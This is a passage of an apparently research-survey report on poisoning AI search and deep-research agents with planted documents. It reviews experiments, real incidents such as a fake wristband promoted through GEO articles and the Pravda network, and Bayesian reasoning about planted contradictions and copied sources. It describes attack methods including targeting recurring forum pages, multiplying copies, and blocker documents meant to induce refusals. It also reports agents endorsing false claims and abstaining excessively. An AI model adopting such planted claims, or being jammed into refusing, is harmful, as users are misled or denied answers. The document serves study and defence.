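| Prefer detailed records to summaries | 67% | 19.8% |
| Cite at least two detailed records | 64% | 21.0% |

The last two instructions describe the weakness of this planted document, which is a summary. An operator would not normally know this in advance, and an attacker could plant a false record instead. The first instruction is closer to what an operator could write without that knowledge. With it, GPT-5.4 still deferred on more than two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do.

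### False conclusions in research reports

An agent writing a long report has more opportunities to correct an early mistake. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write reports on 100 tasks and, for each task, planted documents that supported a false conclusion. They tested two open-source research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. They counted a report as a failure only if it endorsed the false conclusion.

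No report reached the false conclusions without planted documents. With one planted document, an average of 54.7 per cent of reports did. The rate peaked at 61.0 per cent with three documents and was 58.3 per cent with five. In the experiments with fixed documents, by contrast, a second copy of a claim was enough to reverse a model's preference. Perhaps extra copies matter less here because the first document often succeeds alone.

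The position of the planted documents in the search results made almost no difference to the rate, which was 66.2 per cent when they were at the front of the list, 65.5 when spread through it and 64.5 when at the back. This counts against the suggestion that Shah and Ozgur's agents failed because the false article came first, although the models and tasks differed.

The timing of the documents mattered far more. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 per cent of cases when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2 per cent when they arrived during it, and 85.5 per cent when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Research after exposure therefore gives some protection, since it can bring in contrary evidence or displace the false claim from the agent's notes. WebThinker, which condenses what it reads and drafts section by section, adopted the false conclusion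 about half as often as DeerFlow when the documents came first (27.7 against 53.3 per cent), but slightly more often when they came last (87.7 against 83.3 per cent). Its advantage evidently came from the work it did after exposure, not from better judgement when writing the report.

The agents' models could recognise these documents as false when that was their only task. Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with access to search all classified as misleading. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also ran some of the agents. With three planted documents, its agents adopted the false conclusion in 60 per cent of WebThinker reports and 65 per cent of DeerFlow reports. The same model had written the documents and judged the reports, but its judgements matched human labels on 299 of 300 reports.

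DeerFlow's rates were between 60 and 76 per cent, depending on the model. A general instruction to verify evidence reduced them to between 37 and 57 per cent, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim reduced them to between 20 and 58 per cent. Using both methods gave the lowest rates with two of the three models, but with the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was 62 per cent, higher than with either method alone. The checking agent searched the same contaminated collection, so it could find the planted documents again and accept them.

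Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, endorsed the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports with one planted document and 54 per cent with three. The researchers could not alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which a product might reasonably give more weight than pages it found online. Even so, the rate fell to 8 per cent when the documents came from institutions of low standing.

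### Recommendations of products that do not exist

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares searching agents with single-pass retrieval from the same pages. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, consists of requests for product recommendations, 72,039 real pages and three sets of 770 planted ones. The planted pages promote invented brands, as those planted by a television investigation did in the Apollo-9 incident. Pages in the first set assert that the product is good, those in the second work the claim into ordinary guides and reviews, and those in the third add apparent support such as ratings and certificates.

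Agents that could keep searching recommended the invented brands less often than single-pass versions did, for both models tested (Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B). This held with and without a warning about manipulated content, and also when the researchers compared only questions on which both versions had seen a planted page. Searching again therefore gave these agents some protection, but it is unclear whether it made them better at recognising why the evidence was unreliable. The extra searches may have turned up more real products to recommend.

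The main trial covered ten agents and 120 questions. Its fooled rate is the share of runs in which an agent that had seen a planted page went on to recommend the invented brand, even weakly. These are five of the ten:

| Model | Bare claim | Apparent support | Bare claim, after warning | Apparent support, after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
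| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 35.5% | 60.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

The warning helped Kimi-K3 a great deal but hardly helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the ten agents, it added about 1.8 tool calls per question and raised token use by about a quarter. Without the warning, turning on explicit reasoning also lowered the fooled rate in the two models tested, from 47.8 to 38.1 per cent for Kimi-K3 and from 50.3 to 34.2 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B.

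Bi and colleagues also recorded whether an agent ran a search to check the brand and then read a new page from a source that was not planted. Agents did this in about 2 per cent of runs without the warning and 17 per cent with it. The warned agents checked equally often at all three levels, so less checking cannot explain why they recommended the brand more often when the pages added apparent support (38.6 per cent of runs) than when the pages made a bare claim (28.6 per cent).

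Some agents accepted a brand partway through and then checked it, though far more often they never checked. With the warning, agents that checked dropped the brand in nine of 11 cases involving bare claims, six of nine at the middle level and two of three with apparent support. These numbers are too small to compare the levels, but they suggest that most agents that checked a brand then dropped it.

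### Hedging and giving no answer

Most of these studies cannot show how often a planted document makes an agent hedge. Shah and Ozgur do not report refusals separately, but they describe one question on which o1 made ten tool calls and then declined to answer for lack of data, even though several articles contained what it needed. Zhu and colleagues put reports that present the false conclusion as disputed in the same category as reports that never mention it, and Bi and colleagues count a lukewarm recommendation as a failure. In the single *DRNoise* run, GPT-5.4 gave the right answer on 12 tasks, the planted one on 87, and something else on one, so it can have refused at most one task. But the task required an exact answer and only the answer field was graded, so the results do not include any doubts expressed elsewhere in the reply.

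Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, counted missing answers. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, which let them control whether the document was true, relevant and from a reputable-looking site. They tested twelve systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set whose answers models rarely know from training. Each system could make up to 100 tool calls. The table averages three conditions, in which every document was false, irrelevant or from a disreputable-looking site, respectively. Its middle column combines abstentions and exhausted budgets. It was calculated by subtracting correct answers from the paper's reliability-aware score, which in these conditions gives full credit for all three outcomes.

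| System | Correct | Abstained or ran out of searches | Wrong or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| SpiqaDR | 24% | 24% | 52% |
| DR-Tulu | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| Search-R1 | 35% | 2% | 63% |

The GPT-5 systems often withheld an answer, while Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never did. Rousseau and colleagues suspect this is because the training of such models rewards correct final answers and little else, but they did not test this by retraining a model.

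Agents had more trouble rejecting false documents, which appear to answer the question, than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR abstained on 38.0 per cent of questions when every document was irrelevant but on only 15.2 per cent when every document was relevant and false. DR-Tulu's share of wrong answers was 33.8 per cent with the irrelevant documents and 59.1 per cent with the false ones.

At high reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini ran out of searches on 32.0 per cent of questions even when every document was good, and on 62.7 per cent when every site looked disreputable. An attacker who wants to prevent an answer could benefit from an agent that keeps searching until it reaches its limit. The higher figure comes from corrupting everything the agent read, though, and a single planted document might not have that effect.

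Some of the apparent resistance to false documents came from what the models had learned in training. When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly, but accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell almost to zero for all systems. The BrowseComp-Plus result is the better guide for a company's internal records, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

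### Why the rates differ

Some of the differences come from what the attacker can do. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), ranks attackers by capability. The SafeSearch benchmark (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against a broad range of risks from unreliable websites. It assumes an attacker who can insert an entry directly into the search results, for example through an advertising slot or a compromised search tool. Shah and Ozgur's false article needs the same power, because it always comes first. WARP's attacker can only edit pages that agents already visit. In *DRNoise* and HAE-GEO, the retriever decides whether the planted page appears. That hardly limited the attack in *DRNoise*, where GPT-5.4 retrieved the false summary on all 100 tasks.

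The studies also differ in what an agent could find if it looked further, and in what they count as failure.

| Study | Evidence against the planted claim | What counts as failure | Rate of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Ozgur | Articles that give the right answer | Anything but the right answer | 82% (GPT-5) |
| *DRNoise* | Scattered records | The planted answer, on tasks otherwise solved | 73–98% (four strongest models) |
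| Zhu and colleagues | Contrary sources, or none that support it | A report that endorses the claim | 50–76% (open-source agents, three documents) |
| Bi and colleagues | No genuine source that mentions the brand | Any recommendation of the brand | 27–69% (no warning) |

HAE-GEO has the lowest rates, even though an invented brand should be the hardest claim to refute, since no genuine page denies that it exists. This is probably because the agent is asked for recommendations and can list several products, so the invented one has to compete with real ones. A question with one answer makes the agent choose between the planted claim and the truth.

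Results also depend on how success is defined. In 3,520 research runs, Luo and colleagues found that promotional pages almost never made the attacker's product the agent's top choice, a much stricter test than a favourable mention. Pages that invented a criterion for comparing products made the attacker's product the top choice in 16 to 28 per cent of reports. Such a page need not contradict any other source, so an agent that looks only for conflicting claims would have no reason to search again.

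## Audits and incidents in deployed search assistants

Public assistants search the live web, and outsiders can seldom see what they retrieve. In their survey, Luo and colleagues found that none of 34 security studies had planted documents and traced them to the output of a commercial research product. Most of what is known about deployed systems comes from records of what they cite, from people who published false pages to see what would happen, and from audits of how chatbots answer questions about false claims in the news.

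In most of these cases, no reliable page contradicted the planted one. In the bridge example, this would mean that Y was the only year on record. The incidents are therefore better evidence of how easily a new page reaches an assistant than of how the assistant resolves a conflict.

### Pages that research agents keep returning to

Agents often arrive at the same few pages whatever they search for, so an attacker may be able to plant a page where an agent will look, even though the agent writes its own queries. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found this pattern in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, when they gave five research agents 176 questions in 11 topic clusters. Three of the agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, are open systems, so the researchers could log every page Google returned. For OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research, they saw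 only the citations in the finished reports.

They defined the recurrence of a page u over a cluster of questions Q as the share of those questions for which the agent retrieves it:

ρ(u; Q) = (number of questions in Q for which the agent retrieves u) / |Q|

A forum thread that turns up for 8 of 16 questions has a recurrence of 0.5. The researchers looked for recurring pages on eight platforms where the public can post, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. These platforms supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the pages the open agents retrieved, and more than half of those were on Reddit. In at least ten of the 11 clusters, each open agent retrieved at least one of these pages for two or more questions.

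The number of recurring pages varied widely by topic. STORM had 48 for questions about cancelling a Comcast subscription and 24 for dating apps, but three for investing in cryptocurrency and one for weight-loss supplements, where health authorities' websites probably crowd out forums. The researchers chose topics on which they expected people to consult forums, so the figures don't describe web questions in general.

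The two commercial products cited these platforms at very different rates. Gemini took 12.1 per cent of its 5,157 citations from them, and cited one video about cancelling a subscription in answer to 19 questions. OpenAI's agent took three of its 748 citations from them. Whether it retrieved few such pages, or retrieved many and cited other sources, cannot be determined from citations alone.

An attacker who cannot predict an agent's queries can instead target a page that recurs in its searches. This requires some knowledge of which pages recur, which the researchers got from the agents' own search logs. Watching one system reveals only some of the pages another will read. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 of their 181 recurring pages, although both used the same search engine.

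Those measurements all come from the live web, but the attack itself, WARP, was simulated. The researchers refused on ethical grounds to post false content, so they intercepted search results on the way to the three open agents and added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or business. They added the words to the search-result extract for the public page that each agent retrieved most often in the cluster. If the agent did not retrieve that page, its search results stayed the same.

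| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Fictional name in report, given retrieval | Fictional name in report, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38 to 51 per cent as the share of reports that cite the planted text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. The detailed results show that this range is the share of reports that mentioned the fictional name, counting only runs where the agent retrieved the page. Over all runs, 22 to 37 per cent of reports mentioned the fictional name.

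When the agents retrieved the altered page, they named a fictional roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of reports, depending on the agent, but a fictional cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about unknown currencies. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of extracts, the planted text was at most 4 per cent of what they read, but they still named the fictional entity in 30 to 53 per cent of the runs that retrieved that text.

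These rates apply only if the planted words survive moderation and the search engine shows them, and the researchers tested neither condition. As an example of moderation failing, they cite a Chinese Wikipedia editor whose hundreds of invented articles on Russian history went unnoticed for over a decade. All three open agents also ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model than those in current products.

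After a draft of the paper became public, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said that people were already posting there to sway AI answers, and they changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then simulated such an attack on 460 supplement questions, using Co-STORM. The agent retrieved the altered text for 99 of the questions, and in 46 reports it named a compound that does not exist. The moderators' account is evidence that people are attempting this, but it is not known whether any of the real posts changed an assistant's answer.

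### Invented topics on real platforms

Other researchers did publish false content, on subjects they considered harmless. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), they invented ten topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN (a Chinese site for programmers). Each post contained distinctive details, or markers, that would identify it as the source if they reappeared. The researchers then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each topic every day for a week, which gave 210 replies per topic.

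Six of the ten platforms cited the posts about one invented abstract concept. They did so in 76 of the 210 replies, and 73 replies reproduced a marker. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that these six included four that search the English-language web, but that most of the other topics did not spread. One topic failed apparently because the platforms misread its name and searched for something else.

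Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the invented topics most widely, while DeepSeek cited none of them. That could reflect better judgement at DeepSeek or a search index that did not include the new posts. The study's test of success was lenient, because a topic counted as a success if a single reply out of 210 cited a post or repeated a marker. The 36 per cent citation rate for the abstract concept is more informative, but the planted posts had no competition on that subject either.

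### The Apollo-9 wristband

On 15 March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed how an industry insider had got chatbots to recommend a fitness wristband he had invented. He used commercial software for generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems pick it up. The fullest account is the broadcaster's own text, reprinted in Huanqiu's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*.

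His first test took two hours. He published two promotional articles on his social media accounts, then asked one chatbot what the Apollo-9 wristband was like. The chatbot praised its health monitoring, repeated his nonsensical claims about "quantum entanglement" sensors and a "black hole-level" battery, and suggested it for older users. It listed one of that morning's articles as its source.

For the second test, he published 11 articles over three days: eight supposed expert reviews, two industry rankings and a user review. This time he asked for recommendations of health wristbands without naming a product. Two chatbots put the Apollo-9 near the top of their lists. This result is more telling than the first because the planted articles had to compete with real reviews of real products, which a question naming an invented product would not bring up.

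A later account, China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026), describes the practice as embedding hidden instructions, but CCTV's text mentions only false articles, so the practice it reported is planted evidence rather than prompt injection. CCTV did not name the chatbots or say how many the insider tried, so a success rate cannot be calculated from the two successes.

Little is publicly known about how the operators responded. According to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026), some users still received the recommendation a day after the broadcast, although most chatbots soon reported that the product was not real. The article quotes no operator. The companies may have intervened, or the chatbots may have retrieved the news coverage, which by then included many pages calling the Apollo-9 a fake. An AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's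 *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) mentions layered filtering in Tencent's Yuanbao and an experimental fact-checking feature in Alibaba's Qwen, but not how well either works.

Two days after the broadcast, Cheng (2026) reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that regulators had joined experts in warning about the practice. Firms certainly sell it as a service. One GEO firm told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could place them in the top three on any platform. The Star cites Chinese reports of a boiler manufacturer that bought a six-month package and appeared first when users asked assistants for boiler brands. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate such results, and nobody has audited them.

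### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain ran a similar test with a single page. He posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a made-up South Dakota contest, and put himself first. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours. He also invented some traffic police officers famous for hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched for them during the conversation, Google's AI Overview (the generated summary above its search results) named two and described their feats.

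Nobody had written about either subject before. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search interest in hot-dog-eating journalists was flat, which made the category easy to dominate.

A true conflict arose only when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page that claimed to report a later contest and ranked her first. The assistant she was trying to sway (Germain doesn't remember which) kept naming Germain, even though models in laboratory tests often favor the more recent source. Germain thinks his claim held because other pages had repeated it by then, including his own BBC article, which said that it was false. If he is right, the article helped the claim survive by repeating it, much as repetition swayed the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. This remains a guess, because there is only one case and what the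 assistant retrieved is unknown.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew of the problem and were working on it. According to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*, Google later changed its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers and can now demote or remove offending sites, but similar tricks still worked after the change. A spam policy is easier to apply to a known offender than to a new page on an ordinary personal website.

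### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of large-scale planting is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, and some researchers suspect that the material is intended for language models, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It asked each chatbot about 15 false claims the network had spread, phrasing each question in neutral, leading and malicious ways. About a third of the 450 replies repeated the falsehood. Only 56 replies linked to the network's articles, so most of the false replies cannot be traced to the network through their citations.

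Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the alarm in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put their own questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok. Five per cent of the replies repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to the network's sites, mostly with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. They attributed these references to data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources.

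Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. NewsGuard chose claims it knew to be false and included phrasings designed to elicit them, which is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but gives a high failure rate. The two studies also used different chatbots and different claims, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

The disagreement over causes is harder to resolve, because a data void and deliberate planting can occur together. Germain's test involved both, since he chose a subject on which there was nothing to find and then filled the void himself. A lack of good sources explains why an assistant repeats a page, but not why the page is there. The Harvard study is, however, evidence against the stronger claim that the network has swayed chatbots on subjects that reliable outlets cover well.

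Publishing one reliable page may not always be enough to fix the problem, so voids may not be the whole explanation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles on those claims. The Apollo-9 recommendation also persisted after the broadcast. In both cases, it is not known whether the assistants retrieved the correction but did not use it, or never found it.

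### Fewer refusals and more falsehoods

NewsGuard repeated its audits on current news claims, and in August 2025 it compared the results for ten chatbots with those of a year earlier.

| Reply to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The share of replies containing falsehoods almost doubled, from 18 to 35 per cent, but the chatbots also rejected false claims more often, because they had stopped declining to answer. Among replies that gave an answer, the share containing falsehoods rose from 26 per cent (18 out of 69) to 35 per cent. If the questions that the chatbots used to decline were no harder than the rest, nearly half of the 17-point rise came from answering every question. NewsGuard linked the change to web search, which lets chatbots answer questions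 about events after their training but also exposes them to whatever has been published about those events.

The chatbots of August 2025 now have successors. The two audits also used different false claims, so some of the change may be due to that difference. Full Fact's findings from August 2026 indicate that the problem persists, but don't show whether the rate has risen or fallen.

None of these percentages estimates how often an assistant misleads its users, because auditors looking for failures ask about false claims, and most people's questions are about other things. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require sampling real questions and checking the answers, but only the operators have those questions. Phrasing would also matter, since few users try to elicit a false answer.

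An assistant's reply also reveals little about why a false page exists. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Google's AI answers drew on a fictional website for a real company and convinced the reporter for a time that he had missed something important. The site listed the same telephone numbers for a multinational oil storage business as those of a baklava caterer and a taxi service. Whoever built it may have wanted to deceive customers or investors, and may not have been thinking about AI. Google's early advice to put glue on pizza came from an old joke on Reddit. An audit would record both cases as the same kind of failure as one caused by a page planted to mislead an assistant.

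### Whether anyone has jammed an assistant

None of these incidents involved a blocker document. Germain, the insider and the Pravda network all spread claims, and WARP's simulated attacker sought a mention, with refusal explicitly excluded from its goal. The closest thing to a motive for jamming appears in the GEO trade. The operator of the software in the CCTV broadcast said that it could be used to smear competitors, and the summary of Caixin Global's article describes companies that pay to suppress negative coverage in AI answers. This usually means burying the bad news under favourable articles, but a document that made the assistant decline to discuss the company could also suppress it.

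The absence of known jamming cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried it, since users have little to check when an assistant refuses to answer. Misinformation audits would not catch jamming either, because auditors look for false claims and treat a refusal as the safer outcome. In NewsGuard's 2024 figures, chatbots gave no answer to almost a third of the questions, so a few jammed replies would have looked like ordinary caution. A year later the chatbots answered every question in the audit, so an unexplained refusal on such a question would now be easier to notice. To attribute it to a planted document, an investigator would still need to know which pages the assistant had retrieved and how it answered without them.

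## What a contradiction is worth as evidence when it may be planted

We can use Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a belief when evidence arrives, to calculate how much the fourth bridge document should count against the other three. The result depends on how that document came to be written. The figures for the bridge are worked examples based on assumed probabilities, not measurements or figures from the works cited.

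### Three reports against one

Suppose that X and Y are the only possible years and that the agent starts out thinking them equally likely, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Each of the four sources has a reliability of 0.8 and makes its mistakes independently of the others. A report of X is then four times as likely if X is true (0.8) as if Y is true (0.2), so it multiplies the odds for X by 4. A report of Y divides them by 4:

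odds for X = 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 16 to 1

That is a probability of about 94 per cent. Without the contradiction it would have been about 98 per cent (odds of 64 to 1), so the contradiction matters, but the question is still far from open.

Now let someone plant the Y report with probability q, whatever the truth. With probability 1 − q the fourth document is honest and has the usual reliability. The factor by which it multiplies the odds for X becomes

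(q + 0.2(1 − q)) / (q + 0.8(1 − q))

The top line is the probability of seeing a Y report if X is true, and the bottom line is the probability of seeing one if Y is true.

| Probability of planting, q | Factor for the Y report | Odds for X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 16 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | about 43 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 64 to 1 |

At q = 1 the report would appear whichever year was right, so it carries no information. The agent can discount a document without proving that it was planted, because an even chance of planting already removes most of the document's value as evidence. Choosing q is the difficult part, and the attack experiments do not estimate it.

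Suspicion raises the odds for X here only because the agent suspects the Y report alone. If each of the four documents had an even chance of being planted to support the answer it gives, each X report would multiply the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, and the final odds would drop to 2.25 to 1. An agent should therefore become less sure of X if it grows more suspicious of everything it reads, but more sure if it has grounds to suspect the dissenting page in particular.

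### What the planter would have done if Y were true

A company will usually promote its wristband whether or not the product is any good, which fits the assumption that planting happens regardless of the truth. Other planters act only when the truth is against them. Someone who wants the public to believe Y has no need to plant anything if the council's page already gives Y. Such a planter makes a Y report more likely when X is true. If planting is certain in that case, the report has a probability of 1 if X is true and 0.8 if Y is true, so it multiplies the odds for X by 1.25 and becomes slight evidence for the answer it contradicts. The report favours X whenever the probability of planting when X is true exceeds 75 per cent.

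An agent that treated suspicious documents as evidence against their own claims would be easy to exploit, though. Someone who wanted it to reject a true answer could plant a crude document supporting that answer. The last row of the table covers this case, in which planting happens only when Y is true.

| What the planter does | Factor for the Y report | Odds for X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the report is honest) | 0.25 | 16 to 1 |
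| Plants Y whatever the truth | 1 | 64 to 1 |
| Plants Y only when X is true | 1.25 | 80 to 1 |
| Plants Y only when Y is true | 0.2 | about 13 to 1 |

The agent will rarely know which row of the table applies. It can give each policy a probability, average the chance of a Y report across the policies, first assuming X is true and then assuming Y is true, and divide the first average by the second. Equal weights give odds of about 43 to 1 in favor of X. Even with no basis for choosing weights, the agent can conclude that the odds are between 13 to 1 and 80 to 1, which strongly favors X. These odds assume that the other three documents are what they seem.

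A blocker document that calls the records unreliable, without offering a year, needs a different calculation because it bears on the reliability of the other three documents. Suppose the agent is initially 90 per cent sure that the records are sound, and that unsound records would make each document no better than a coin toss. Three reports of X then make X 96 per cent likely. An honest warning, again with a reliability of 0.8, lowers that to 90 per cent, while a warning that someone would have planted whether or not the records were sound leaves it at 96. An honest warning lowers confidence in X further if unsound records would mean that all three documents had copied one faulty register, since their agreement would then prove little. In that case, the probability of X falls from 90 to 76 per cent.

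### Copies counted as witnesses

The multiplication is valid only if the sources err independently. Suppose the planter posts five copies of the Y document. An agent that takes them for five witnesses divides the odds by 4 five times:

odds for X = 4³ / 4⁵ = 1/16

The correct odds are 16 to 1 for X, but the calculation now gives 16 to 1 against it, even though the copies added no evidence beyond the first document.

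The agent can avoid most of this error without being certain that the documents are copies. Five independent sources with a reliability of 0.8 would all be wrong about once in 3,000 cases, so when five documents agree against good evidence, a common origin quickly becomes the better explanation. A prior chance of only 2.5 per cent that they share an origin is enough to bring the odds back to even. The table assumes that the five Y documents either all derive from one source or are all independent.

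| Prior chance of a common origin | Odds for X, if the three X documents are known to be independent | Odds for X, if they are equally open to doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 |
| 10% | 3.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 50% | 11 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100% | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

In the last column, where the newspaper and the engineering history may both have taken the date from the council, the two sides are almost equally well supported. The agent can't settle the matter by counting documents and has to find out where each one got its information. The models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments fall short even of this calculation, because repeated text swayed them even when it came from a single named user.

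### One author with many names

Copies are harder to discount when each appears under a different name. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, described the general problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store data or do calculations for one another. Such networks give the same task to several machines so that one hostile machine cannot spoil the result. This protection fails if the several machines are really one machine using forged identities, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

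He proved that, without a trusted authority to vouch for identities, a network can prevent the attack only under conditions that no large system could meet. The network can test newcomers by demanding work that one participant could not do for two, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. But an attacker with five times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as five. If the network tests newcomers one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer each time and add identities without limit. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not help either, because enough false members can vouch for any number of others.

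Similarly, in a corpus, one person can open forum accounts one after another, and a group of planted websites can cite each other. Douceur's arithmetic also applies. If a system can tolerate a fraction φ of its identities being false, and each attacker can pose as g participants, it can tolerate only φ/g of the participants being attackers. A method that fails only when most sources are planted would therefore tolerate only 10 per cent of authors being hostile if each of them ran five accounts.

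A company wiki with one login per employee already has the identity-certifying authority that Douceur's argument calls for. The open web has domain registrars, but they will sell one buyer as many names as the buyer pays for. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers that mention the attack and found that about half either recommended certifying identities, as Douceur had, or offered no solution.

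### Weights for sources of unequal reliability

Real sources differ in reliability, so a fair count has to give some more weight than others. The best weight for a source of reliability r, when there are two equally likely answers and the sources err independently, is

w = log(r / (1 − r))

The result appears in Nitzan and Paroush (1982), *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. It is Bayes' rule in another form, since adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. With natural logarithms, a source of reliability 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, one of 0.8 gets 1.39 and one of 0.6 gets 0.41, so one source of reliability 0.9 outweighs five of 0.6. A source that is right half the time gets zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

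Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, show how much the weights improve accuracy in a group of five people, two of whom are right 90 per cent of the time and three 60 per cent. Following one of the best two gives the right answer in 90.0 per cent of cases. A simple majority is right in only 87.7 per cent, so counting the weaker members' votes equally makes the group less accurate than either of its best members. The weighted vote is right in 92.7 per cent. Under it, the two best members decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

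Shapley and Grofman then drop the assumption of independence and give an example in which one of three voters is sure to be wrong, nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. If all three agree, they must be wrong, so a two-to-one majority is more trustworthy than a unanimous vote, and no system of weighting the votes can capture that. They suggest in a note that a malicious opponent might have had the means to deceive or bribe exactly one voter. Someone who can plant one document is in a similar position.

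To handle voters who influence each other, they sort the voters into blocs, find the best decision for each bloc, and weight each bloc as one voter. Five copies of the Y document would form one bloc of reliability 0.8 and get a single weight of 1.39. This restores the correct odds of 16 to 1, provided the agent can tell which documents belong together. A planter can try to prevent this by rewording the copies and spreading them over several sites.

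The weights also require a value for r. Shapley and Grofman mention that, on fairly reasonable assumptions, a voter's weight can be estimated well from how often the voter sides with the majority. RA-RAG, a retrieval system that weights its sources, likewise estimates their reliability from how well they agree with one another. But if planted sources form the majority, this method gives them the highest weights and gives honest sources lower weights because they disagree.

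### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Bovens and Hartmann's *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) gives a fuller account of how to judge a claim and its sources together. In their basic model, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The agent doesn't know which, and uses the reports to work out both how probable the claim is and how probable it is that the source is reliable.

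Suppose each bridge source has a 60 per cent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one is a randomiser that picks either year with equal probability. A single report is then right 80 per cent of the time, as before, and three reports of X and one of Y again give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of X. But the agent now also learns about the sources. The chance that each of the three agreeing sources is reliable rises from 60 to 71 per cent, while for the source that gave Y it falls to 4 per cent, so the agent would give that source almost no weight in the next dispute.

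Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested how people revise their trust in sources that are independent or partly dependent, and their results supported this model. When independent witnesses tell the same story, their agreement is hard to explain unless the story is true. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter of the same book, covers the case in which an unlikely claim becomes more believable than a likely one would after several independent witnesses report it. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, adds that a witness who reports something improbable may lose credibility, and that the agreement of independent witnesses can restore it.

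This reasoning gives planted copies too much weight, especially when the claim is specific. Suppose there are ten equally likely wrong years for the bridge instead of one. An honest source then gives any particular wrong year only 2 per cent of the time, so each report multiplies the odds in favour of its year by 40 (0.8 divided by 0.02). Five copies of Y, mistaken for independent sources, would now outweigh three reports of X by 1,600 to 1 instead of 16 to 1.

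According to *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021), philosophers usually read a group of formal results, the impossibility theorems, as showing that agreement between reports adds support for a claim only if each report supports it on its own. If five reports would have appeared whether or not the claim was true, each multiplies the odds of the claim by 1, so together they leave the odds unchanged.

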